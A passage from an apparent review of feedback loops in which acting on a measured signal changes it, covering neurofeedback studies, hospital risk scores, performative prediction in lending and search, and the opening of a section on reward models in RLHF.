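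The sham feedback was also an equal mix of the true arousal estimate and an artificial signal. A similar result for real and sham feedback is therefore less informative than it would be if the sham had been unrelated to the user. The performance gain over silence still stands, but the reanalysis does not establish whether people achieved it by changing the state the feedback was meant to train.

### Lower beta and stronger tremor

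Patients with Parkinson's disease can learn to lower their own beta power, which some adaptive stimulators use as a control signal. He, Mostofi and colleagues trained 12 patients to do this in the days after surgery to implant their electrodes (*Subthalamic beta-targeted neurofeedback speeds up movement initiation but increases tremor*, 2020).

Each patient watched a basketball on a screen. Every quarter of a second, a computer checked the beta power over the previous half-second, and the ball dropped if that power exceeded a threshold. In training trials, patients tried to keep the ball up, for example by imagining that they were moving a hand. In control trials, they only watched it. A few seconds after the ball disappeared, a cue signaled them to pinch their fingers together.

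Training worked by the measures the team had chosen. The share of time with high beta fell from 22.4% in the control trials to 17.4%, and the average reaction time fell from 511 to 487 milliseconds. But five patients had tremor during the experiment, so the team could compare their tremor with activity on the opposite side of the brain. Tremor was stronger during training in seven of the nine comparisons. Two of these patients returned the next day, and their tremor increased more with training than it had on the first day.

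The patients lowered their beta and did start moving sooner, so beta was still a valid measure of slowness. But beta reflects only part of the disease, and as that part improved, another got worse. When He and colleagues compared training and control trials with similar beta levels, neither tremor nor reaction time differed significantly, which suggests that the effort of the task was not the main cause. Beta-triggered stimulation has a related limit. He, Baig and colleagues (2023) found in *Beta-triggered adaptive deep brain stimulation during reaching movement in Parkinson’s disease* that it relieved tremor less than continuous stimulation did.

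The experiment had no sham condition, so it can't show whether accurate feedback was necessary or imagining movement would have been enough. It provides only a little evidence about habituation, because the training was short and the team measured control of the signal, not the response to each drop of the ball. Four patients trained on two consecutive days, and on the second day their control of the ball improved in six of the eight brain hemispheres tested, so the feedback had not lost its effect overnight.

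### Bose's case against rewarding calm

Bose argues that all current meditation wearables share the flaw of rewarding a signal instead of the benefit they promise. His central claim is that the strategy with the highest expected device score (R) is generally not the one with the highest expected real benefit to the user (V).

| What the user does | Score R | Benefit V |
|---|---|---|
| Pays attention to the breath | 70 | 10 |
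| Breathes slowly while planning dinner | 90 | 3 |
| Suppresses every emotion | 80 | −2 |

A user who follows the score will settle on breathing slowly and planning dinner, and will believe the training is going well. Bose worries most about emotional suppression, because it can quieten the same bodily signals as real composure and may do harm over time.

To avoid these problems, he proposes four design criteria. A device should have a single measurable target, and he recommends the moment when the mind starts to wander. It should give a neutral cue when that happens and never reward a good state with pleasant sounds, scores or badges. It should detect wandering only from EEG, in half-second windows, because waiting for heart rate or breathing to change would delay the cue by several seconds. Finally, its makers should judge it by how well people meditate without it.

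For the last criterion, Bose describes a ten-week test. In the first two weeks, the device records the user but gives no cues. For the next six weeks, it gives cues except in one session a week. In the last two weeks, the user meditates without the device, and a phone app occasionally asks whether their mind has wandered. The device succeeds only if users notice their mind wandering sooner in the last two weeks than in the first two.

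Bose argues this without reporting new data. He assumes that users will find the easiest way to a high score, but Annicchiarico and colleagues note that a significant proportion of people never gain effective control of such signals. Different strategies also don't always break the link between a signal and what it stands for. In *Beta band oscillations in motor cortex reflect neural population signals*, three monkeys learned to raise and lower beta with different patterns of brain activity, but high and low beta still had a consistent effect on how soon they began to move.

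The ban on rewards may achieve less than Bose hopes. He says that users gain nothing from a shortcut if there is no reward, but they may treat the device's silence as a reward and learn whatever keeps it quiet. Similarly, in the basketball task, the ball's only movement was to drop when beta was high, and patients learned to prevent the drops.

The transfer test is the strongest part of the proposal, because learning only to change the sensor's reading doesn't help the user once the sensor is removed. The test would still need a comparison group, since ten weeks of meditation could improve attention without any device. Bose asks for sham controls elsewhere in the paper but doesn't include them in the test's criterion for success. The weekly sessions without cues could also help to detect habituation when the cues stop making a difference. A user who has learned to manage without cues will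 notice mind-wandering quickly in both kinds of session, while a user who has stopped responding to them will notice it slowly in both.

Some studies of Parkinson's disease are a first step towards such a test. In *Opportunities and challenges for deep brain stimulation electrode-guided neurofeedback for symptom mitigation*, Bichsel, Imbach and Gassert (2025) review two experiments their own group ran with 16 patients in all. After about six minutes of practice at lowering beta, patients could still lower it with the feedback switched off, though less than with it on. *Deep brain electrical neurofeedback allows Parkinson patients to control pathological oscillations*, the report of the first experiment, also describes a link between lower beta and better movement two days after training. It is still unclear whether the skill lasts for weeks or makes daily life easier, and Bichsel and colleagues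 call the evidence on movement across such studies mixed.

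## Hospital risk scores whose warnings change the outcome

A hospital risk score estimates how likely a patient is to suffer an event such as kidney failure or death within a set time. Developers fit it to the records of past patients, so it usually estimates the risk under the care those patients received. Once the score is in use, staff see its warnings and may give extra care, and the hospital then records the outcome after that care.

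The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates a patient's chance of septic shock, a dangerous complication of infection, under standard care alone. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and that TREWS reduced deaths and organ failure. When antibiotics prevent the shock, the hospital records a high-risk patient who stayed well.

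The hidden state is the risk a patient would face without extra treatment, the score is the signal, and the extra treatment is the intervention. In the anaesthesia case, a drug disturbed the reading itself. Here, the score can be right when staff read it, but their response then changes the outcome the hospital uses to check it. This is outcome change, as in the flood example, where the warning looked like a false alarm because the town put up barriers.

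### A score that defeats itself

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and a score predicts this correctly. An alert fires for any risk above 30%, so staff treat all 100, and the treatment halves their risk. The score predicted 40 events but only 20 occur, so it seems to overestimate the risk twofold.

The hospital then retrains the score on these records without accounting for treatment. The new version predicts a 20% risk, which is correct only for patients who get the extra treatment. It stops sending alerts, so staff stop giving the extra treatment, and the 40 events return.

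| Version of the score | Predicted risk | Alert? | Events among 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 |

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can leave a model's predictions alternating permanently between two values, though under other conditions they converge. They compare the problem to a country that vaccinates widely against flu, sees few cases the next year and concludes that it no longer needs the vaccine.

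Retraining can also distort a score's estimate of a single risk factor. In another of their examples, a score for emergency admissions shows that a certain drug is dangerous, so doctors take patients off it. A new score that links the original prescriptions to later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

A hospital can do harm by abandoning a score that seems to exaggerate risk, even if it doesn't retrain any model. The review *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that the models linked to the most successful treatments may look the least accurate. It suggests measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, because poor accuracy could be a sign of success when they follow them often.

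A gap between predicted and actual outcomes could also be a sign that the score has simply aged. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011 in Britain and Ireland, its average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Better surgery and aftercare could have produced that gap even if nobody had acted on the score. Retraining makes sense for a score that has aged but would be a mistake in the alert example, and a table of predictions and outcomes looks much the same in both cases.

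### A prognosis that confirms itself

The opposite loop begins when a poor prognosis leads staff to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that rations ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, by refusing it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on past records estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years, such patients don't get ECMO, and they die. After being retrained on these cases, the model estimates their chance at 0%. ECMO may have improved enough over those five years to save some of them, but the hospital can't tell because it gave ECMO to none of them.

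Doctors can create this loop without software. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that when a team judges treatment futile and withdraws it, the patient's death appears to prove the team right. Software that learns from such deaths could worsen the problem and spread it.

According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prophecy can also fulfil itself without changing the outcome. A patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors stopped treatment. The record looks the same whether stopping treatment caused an avoidable death or only changed how the patient died, so doctors can't use it to learn how good their prognosis was.

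### Harmful models that look accurate

A self-confirming score can pass its checks, whereas a self-defeating one produces a visible discrepancy. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre keeps the treatment for the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who were benefiting from it.

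The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of a model's accuracy. In this example, it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy doubles six-month survival in the first group but doesn't change it in the second.

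| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises because the patients harmed were the ones it had already predicted would do badly. AUC can also rise when the model helps patients. This would happen if the centre had previously treated nobody, and the model led it to start treating a group with a good prognosis who benefited. Interpreting the change in AUC therefore requires knowing how the centre treated patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups.

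AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. *Calibration* measures how well its predicted probabilities match actual outcomes, for example whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival actually survive. Checking calibration would reveal the problem with the radiotherapy policy, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed outcomes, because doctors either treated patients as before or changed treatment only where it had no effect.

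Many developers skip this check. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% while building and first testing them.

### Simulated models in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*) used simulations to estimate how much damage these loops could do, drawing on the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained models on real records and assumed that staff acted on some of the correct warnings. Where the action worked, they changed the recorded outcome from harm to no harm.

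Each model's alarm threshold was set to catch 90% of the patients who had the event it was meant to predict. *Specificity* was the share of the other patients for whom the model raised no alarm. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.

Their earlier preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that in the Boston records, warnings that prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. Among 100 patients who were going to survive, false alarms would rise from 56 to 73.

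The loss is surprisingly large for so few changed records, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also assumed that neglect harmed 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe. If a few patients who look healthy die, the model needs a lower threshold to still catch 90% of deaths, which causes more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect.

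One model can also degrade the data used to train another. Preventing kidney injury prevents some deaths, and 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the New York training data were linked to such an injury. In one simulation, a kidney model's warnings prevented half of the injuries it had correctly predicted, which removed 185 of those deaths from the records. A model then trained to predict death had a specificity of 0.54 instead of 0.63. Across the simulations of this kind, specificity fell by 8% to 15%.

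When the simulated hospital ran both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. When staff act on one model's warning, they change the patient's condition, so the other model's prediction is out of date. The simulation counted every outdated prediction as a failure, although many would presumably still have been roughly right. Hospitals could issue new predictions after each change in care, but collecting fresh data every time would be expensive.

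### Patients managed without the score

The most direct remedy is a *holdout group*, a random set of patients whose scores staff don't see. These patients still receive ordinary care. Their outcomes show the risk without the extra action that scores prompt, and developers can retrain the score on data from this group alone.

Suppose the hospital in the alert example sees 1,000 such patients a year and withholds the score from 100 of them. About 40 of the 100 will have the event, compared with 20 if staff had seen the alerts. The hospital learns that the risk without alerts is still about 40%, but 20 more patients have the event, and with only 100 patients the estimate could easily be off by 10 percentage points.

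Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how large the group should be. A small group produces an inaccurate score for everyone else, while a large one denies too many people the benefit of the score. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, which doctors use to decide who should take preventive aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one of their two methods puts the best size at about 10,300 and the other at about 13,300, or roughly 3%. These estimates are rough because they rely on published figures and synthetic data. In general, they advise erring on the large side, because the total harm can rise quickly when the group is too small and rises more slowly when it is too large.

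Withholding a useful warning at random is ethically uncomfortable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout group the whole population gets worse predictions, so going without one can do more harm. This argument is stronger for tooth decay than for septic shock, and they accept that it fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. It also applies only if the score needs updating.

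A holdout group can fail if staff learn what the score tends to flag and use that knowledge when treating patients without a score. Assigning separate staff to the two groups would help. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace the holdout group, because staff may have had good reasons for not treating them that the records don't show.

### Using records of treatment

If hospitals can't withhold the score, they can at least record which warnings staff acted on. Vaid and colleagues tried two ways of using such records, but neither fully restored performance. One gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on a prediction for that patient, but the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. The other dropped patients whose predictions staff had acted on from the training data, which left fewer examples of the events the model was meant to predict.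 If the records were poor, developers might have to discard every patient who had triggered an alert.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a milder version, which gives less weight to outcomes that a prediction influenced. This would slow the self-confirming loop but leave less data to use. It would do little for the ECMO model unless some doctors had treated patients despite a poor prognosis.

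Weighting the untreated patients is another way to estimate the risk without treatment. Suppose staff treat 80 of the 100 patients in the alert example and leave 20 untreated. If each of the 100 had the same 20% chance of going untreated, each untreated patient can represent five patients, so eight events among the 20 would imply 40 among the 100 if nobody had been treated. But if staff left those 20 untreated because they looked healthier in ways that nobody recorded, perhaps only four would have the event, and the estimate would be 20. Weighting would be impossible if staff treated everyone who triggered an alert, because there would be no untreated patients.

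Feng and colleagues add that these chances are hard to estimate because clinicians' trust in a score changes over time. They propose monitoring only untreated patients and comparing those with the same predicted risk from one period to the next. This works if the records contain everything that influenced the choice of treatment, or if the unrecorded influences cause the same bias throughout. For example, if untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have always had events 20% of the time, a jump to 35% is still a warning sign that statistical tests can detect.

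A more ambitious approach is to change what the model predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend "prediction under intervention", which would give each patient in the alert example two risks, 40% without the extra treatment and 20% with it. Twenty events among 100 treated patients would then match the model's prediction instead of making it look wrong. Such a model ideally needs data from randomised trials of the treatment. With ordinary records, it has the same problem as weighting, because doctors choose whom to treat for reasons the data may not contain.

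### Trials that judge patients' outcomes

A cluster-randomised trial can directly show whether patients are better off, which none of these corrections does. The trial gives the score to randomly chosen wards or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere. It would have revealed the harm from the radiotherapy policy, because more patients would have died at the centres with the model, regardless of the model's AUC. The wards without the score could also serve as a holdout group for retraining.

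Balcarcel and colleagues favour such trials but acknowledge that they are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital starts using a score is cheaper, but other changes in care at the same time can distort the result.

### What guidance on updating asks for

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues examined guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency. Both agencies call for monitoring after deployment, but mostly of predictive performance. At least four FDA researchers know about the problem, since they worked on the study with Feng. Balcarcel and colleagues report that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used reporting guideline, does not require developers to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatments might affect its later performance.

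Researchers give similar advice. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally, monitoring it and updating it when calibration is poor, but warn that acting on a model can invalidate its predictions. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes four kinds of maintenance: designing models to be stable, planning for known changes such as new software, monitoring performance automatically, and responding to users' complaints. The automatic monitoring would track a model's impact as well as its accuracy and trigger an update when performance falls. In the alert example, a system that reacted to accuracy alone would detect the twofold overestimate and start the retraining that switches the alerts off.

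Few hospitals seem to have reached that point. Of the 56 models that Saelmans and colleagues reviewed, only seven (13%) had been updated after going into use. At least four of those updates were recalibrations, which adjust a model's predictions to match recorded outcomes.

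## Predictive models retrained on data they helped to create

The hospital score that switched off its own alerts is an example of what machine-learning researchers call *performative prediction*, in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. They borrowed "performative" from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is performative because saying it makes the promise.

A standard example is a bank that trains a model on past loans to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting, and charges a higher interest rate when the estimate is high. The hidden state is how reliably the applicant would repay on ordinary terms, the signal is the predicted risk, and the intervention is the interest rate.

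*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a bank's lending model can change its own data. The first is outcome change, where a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay and so can cause defaults that would not otherwise have happened. The bank might deal with this by predicting the risk at each interest rate separately. The second is a shortcut, where applicants adjust their finances to suit the model without becoming more likely to repay, and this is harder to fix. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out that the bank's future data may cover only the loans it approved.

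### Stable and optimal models

Machine learning usually assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, replaced this with a *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the distribution of applicants and outcomes that the bank would see if it used that model. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, on the data it induces:

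performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest loss on data collected while the current model is in use, then deploys it. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it induces gives the same model back. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it induces.

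Under the map, a given model always produces the same data, whichever model the bank used before. Real borrowers' data also depends on earlier models, since someone who defaulted under last year's model still has the default on their record.

The idea of a stable prediction is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that some forecast will still come true, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. An outcome measured as a percentage can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the outcome must equal the forecast at some point in that range.

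### The coin example, with borrowers

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same formulas can describe loans. Let X be +1 for applicants who have missed a payment in the past and −1 for those who haven't, and suppose the two groups are equally large:

chance of default = 1/2 + μX + εθX

predicted chance = 1/2 + θX

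Here μ is how much the payment record matters by itself, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, then without a model 60% of the first group and 40% of the second default, so the first trained model has θ = 0.1. These default rates are higher than any real bank would accept, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Once the bank uses the model, the rates become 62.5% and 37.5%. Retraining then gives θ = 0.125, and retraining again gives about 0.131. The process settles where θ = μ + εθ, which means θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.133.

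At that point the predictions are exactly right, but another model has a lower performative risk. With squared loss, the risk has two parts:

performative risk = (predicted chance − actual chance)² + actual chance × (1 − actual chance)

The first part is the model's error. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the prediction is correct, and it is greatest when the actual chance is 50%. A bank can therefore lower its loss by pushing borrowers' chances away from 50%, even if its predictions become less accurate. Substituting the formulas above gives a risk of 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2.

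| Model | θ | Predicted risk after a missed payment | Actual risk | Error | Uncertainty | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trained | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.0006 | 0.2344 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model overstates the default risk of people with a missed payment by five percentage points and understates everyone else's by the same amount. Compared with the stable model, it causes about 17 more defaults per 1,000 people in the first group and prevents about 17 per 1,000 in the second. It scores better because it makes people more predictable, which the bank and its customers may not want.

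Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between *learning*, fitting the current data better, and *steering*, moving the data to where prediction is easier. The optimal model in this example gains only from steering. On the data that the stable model produces, its loss would be 0.2367, worse than the stable model's 0.2322, so a bank that tested it on existing records would reject it. If the bank deployed it, its effect on borrowers would bring the loss down to 0.2300.

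It is hard to verify that a model is optimal. A bank can check for stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. To check for optimality, it would have to know how borrowers would respond to every model it has never used.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, found the same trade-off in a broader model of yes-or-no outcomes. When outcomes move towards the forecast, minimising performative risk pushes both the forecast and the outcome towards the extremes. If the forecast has at least half the weight in determining the outcome, the best strategy is to predict 0% or 100%. But when outcomes move away from the forecast, as when drivers crowd onto a road forecast to be clear, a forecaster who ignores the feedback can make more biased predictions and shift the outcome further than one who minimises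 performative risk. This happens in the simplest version of the model, which starts from equilibrium.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity of the data < strong convexity of the loss ÷ smoothness of the loss

*Sensitivity* is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. *Smoothness* is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit, so a lower number means a smoother loss. *Strong convexity* is the minimum upward curvature of the loss on either side of its lowest point.

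To see why this works, suppose the sensitivity is 0.5, the smoothness 2 and the strong convexity 4. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most 0.5, which changes the slope of the loss by at most 1. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least 4, its lowest point moves by at most a quarter of a unit. Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance to the stable model at least fourfold. In general, each round multiplies the distance by at most

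feedback factor = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity

and the process must converge if this factor is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the data are not very sensitive and the loss curves sharply. If feedback is weak, then, a bank that simply keeps retraining will end up near the optimum.

All the conditions matter. If the loss is a straight line, its lowest point is always at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, no matter how weak the feedback is.

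Retraining can also fail if a small change in the predictions causes a sudden jump in the data. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever, much as the hospital's alerts went off and on, and no stable model exists. Such jumps are common because organisations often act on a cutoff, such as approving every applicant below a certain risk.

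Retraining can still converge when the factor is above 1, because the factor is only a worst-case bound. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the factor is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model by any method can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists believe that problem has no efficient solution. The result holds even with squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. It concerns the hardest cases with many parameters, so a particular bank's problem might still be easy.

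### Applicants who adapt to the score

*Strategic classification* is the branch of this research that deals with people who change their details to get a better score. Perdomo and colleagues simulated it with a public credit dataset. Their applicants could change some details, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against the cost of making changes, which grew with the square of the change. The best choice is then

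new value = old value − ε × weight

where the weight is how much the model counts that detail towards default risk, and a larger ε means that changes are cheaper. For example, if each open credit line has a weight of 0.2 and ε is 5, every applicant closes one. The simulation assumes that this has no effect on whether they repay, so the old model now underestimates everyone's risk.

This is a mild form of gaming. Since every applicant closes one credit line, the differences between applicants stay the same, and a retrained model can correct for the shift. If only some people knew about the rule or could afford to follow it, a low number of credit lines might indicate either a careful borrower or a well-informed one. A retrained model could then give the number less weight, but it couldn't recover the lost information.

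The bank could instead try to anticipate the applicants' response and choose the optimal model. Earlier researchers had shown that finding this model is computationally hard in general. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that even a local optimum, which the bank can't improve by changing one decision at a time, can be hard to find.

### Stability by mixing models

Two papers from 2026 avoid these obstacles by letting the bank use several models and pick one at random for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

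In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that an equal mixture of the models from any *no-regret* algorithm becomes stable, for every possible distribution map. Regret is the total loss of all the models deployed so far, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

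The proof works because no-regret guarantees already cover the worst case, in which an opponent sees each model and then chooses the data that model will do worst on. Borrowers' responses to a model can't be worse than that. The theorem requires losses with an upper limit, and the usual no-regret algorithms also need the loss to be convex, or bowl-shaped. The theorem doesn't require strong convexity, weak feedback or a continuous response.

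If the forecaster in the alternating example retrains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest, its predictions after a first outcome of 0 are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. Half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed prediction would have done better on them than 1/2. The predictions are stable in this sense, but the outcomes keep alternating, and every prediction near 1/2 is still wrong by about 1/2.

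This method may require a great many deployments. Farina and Perdomo's other 2026 paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduces the number to roughly

number of parameters × log(1 ÷ tolerance)

where the tolerance is how far the mixture may fall short of perfect stability. With 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 140 deployments if constants and smaller factors are ignored. On the same rough basis, the earlier method could need a million. The new algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the remaining range of models. It assumes a convex loss but, again, nothing about how people respond. Farina and Perdomo also proved that, for very small tolerances, no method can do much better in the worst case.

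The second paper also connects mixtures with the older theory. The new algorithm also finds a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture. If the feedback factor is 1 or less, the bank can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get a single stable model.

### What retraining settles on

A proof of convergence doesn't show whether the final model is any good. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, addresses this by splitting the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the *stable signal*, and a part that does:

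outcome = stable signal + feedback × prediction

Suppose a bank predicts how many payments each borrower will miss. On ordinary terms, Anna would miss three and Ben two, and these numbers are the stable signal. Each predicted missed payment raises the borrower's interest rate enough to cause another half a missed payment, so the feedback is 0.5. The stable prediction is the signal divided by (1 − feedback), which is six for Anna and four for Ben. Both predictions are double the number on ordinary terms, but the ranking is right.

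If feedback is 1 or more, predictions grow without limit. With feedback of 1.5, the prediction for Ben rises from two missed payments to five, then 9.5. Hardt proved that regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, restores convergence if the penalty is strong enough. A penalty that halves each retrained prediction makes Ben's settle at four and Anna's at six. But these predictions are too low, because a prediction of four leads Ben to miss eight payments. If the bank needs only a ranking, it can rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size after each round, which works for positive feedback of any strength. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking of the stable signal but not its size.

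That conclusion assumes that each round has enough data for an exact fit and that feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt also considers unequal feedback. Suppose Ben has little money to spare, so his feedback strength is 0.6, while Anna's is 0.2.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on ordinary terms | 3 | 2 |
| Stable prediction, feedback 0.5 for both | 6 | 4 |
| Stable prediction, feedback 0.2 for Anna and 0.6 for Ben | 3.75 | 5 |

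In the last row, the model rates Ben as the greater risk, although he would be the more reliable borrower on equal terms. He does miss five payments (2 + 0.6 × 5), so the bank's records support the prediction, and retraining on them does not change it.

This is why stability does not rule out proxy drift. The model is accurate on the data it induces, but its predictions no longer indicate how reliable people are on ordinary terms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a bank sees there never contradict its model. Five is the right number for Ben if the bank is estimating next year's losses, but it is misleading if the bank is deciding who deserves a cheap loan.

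Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. The stable signal is human-written text. If each new training set is 90% generated and 10% human, the gap between the model's predictions and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, and after 22 rounds less than a tenth of it remains. Keeping all the old generated text in the training data slows the narrowing of this gap but doesn't prevent it. With no human text, the model's predictions don't change. However, Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, and other researchers have found that repeated training on finite samples of generated text can make a model's output less varied.

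### The size of the effects in real systems

When a search engine predicts that a page is relevant, it places the page near the top, where people are more likely to click on it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

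A page that gets 100 clicks in first place would get about 58 in second, so a model that treated clicks as a direct measure of relevance would make a large error. Because the experiment rearranged the results at random, it is strong evidence that position affects clicks, although the 80 volunteers may not be typical of all users. The experiment did not retrain a model on these clicks, so it doesn't show how far a search engine would drift. Researchers have developed many ways to correct click data for position.

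Effects in advertising can be smaller. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a 2015 study in which moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%.

The evidence from schools is less clear. Wisconsin uses a model to identify pupils at risk of dropping out so that schools can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the model with nearly a decade of data. Farina and Perdomo cite this study as showing that pupils just below the model's cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it, which would mean the label had a large effect. But Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that the researchers found no improvement in graduation among pupils labelled high-risk.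 In the version of the study published in 2025, the researchers question how much individual predictions add where inequality drives the outcomes. If the labels had little effect, the model also did little to change its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues chose how strongly applicants respond in their lending simulation, so it can't show how large the effect is in real lending. A bank could measure the effect of its interest rates by varying them at random among similar applicants. Gaming would be harder to measure because applicants respond to what they believe about the model as a whole, so the bank would need to compare groups who faced different models.

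## Language models optimised against a learned reward

A language model that answers questions is meant to write answers that people would judge to be good. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and asking people to judge every answer during training would be far too slow. Developers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The hidden state is the quality of an answer, the signal is the reward model's score, and the intervention is whatever the developers do to raise that score.

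### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. When a user asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it was worth checking recent sources. The user preferred the second answer.

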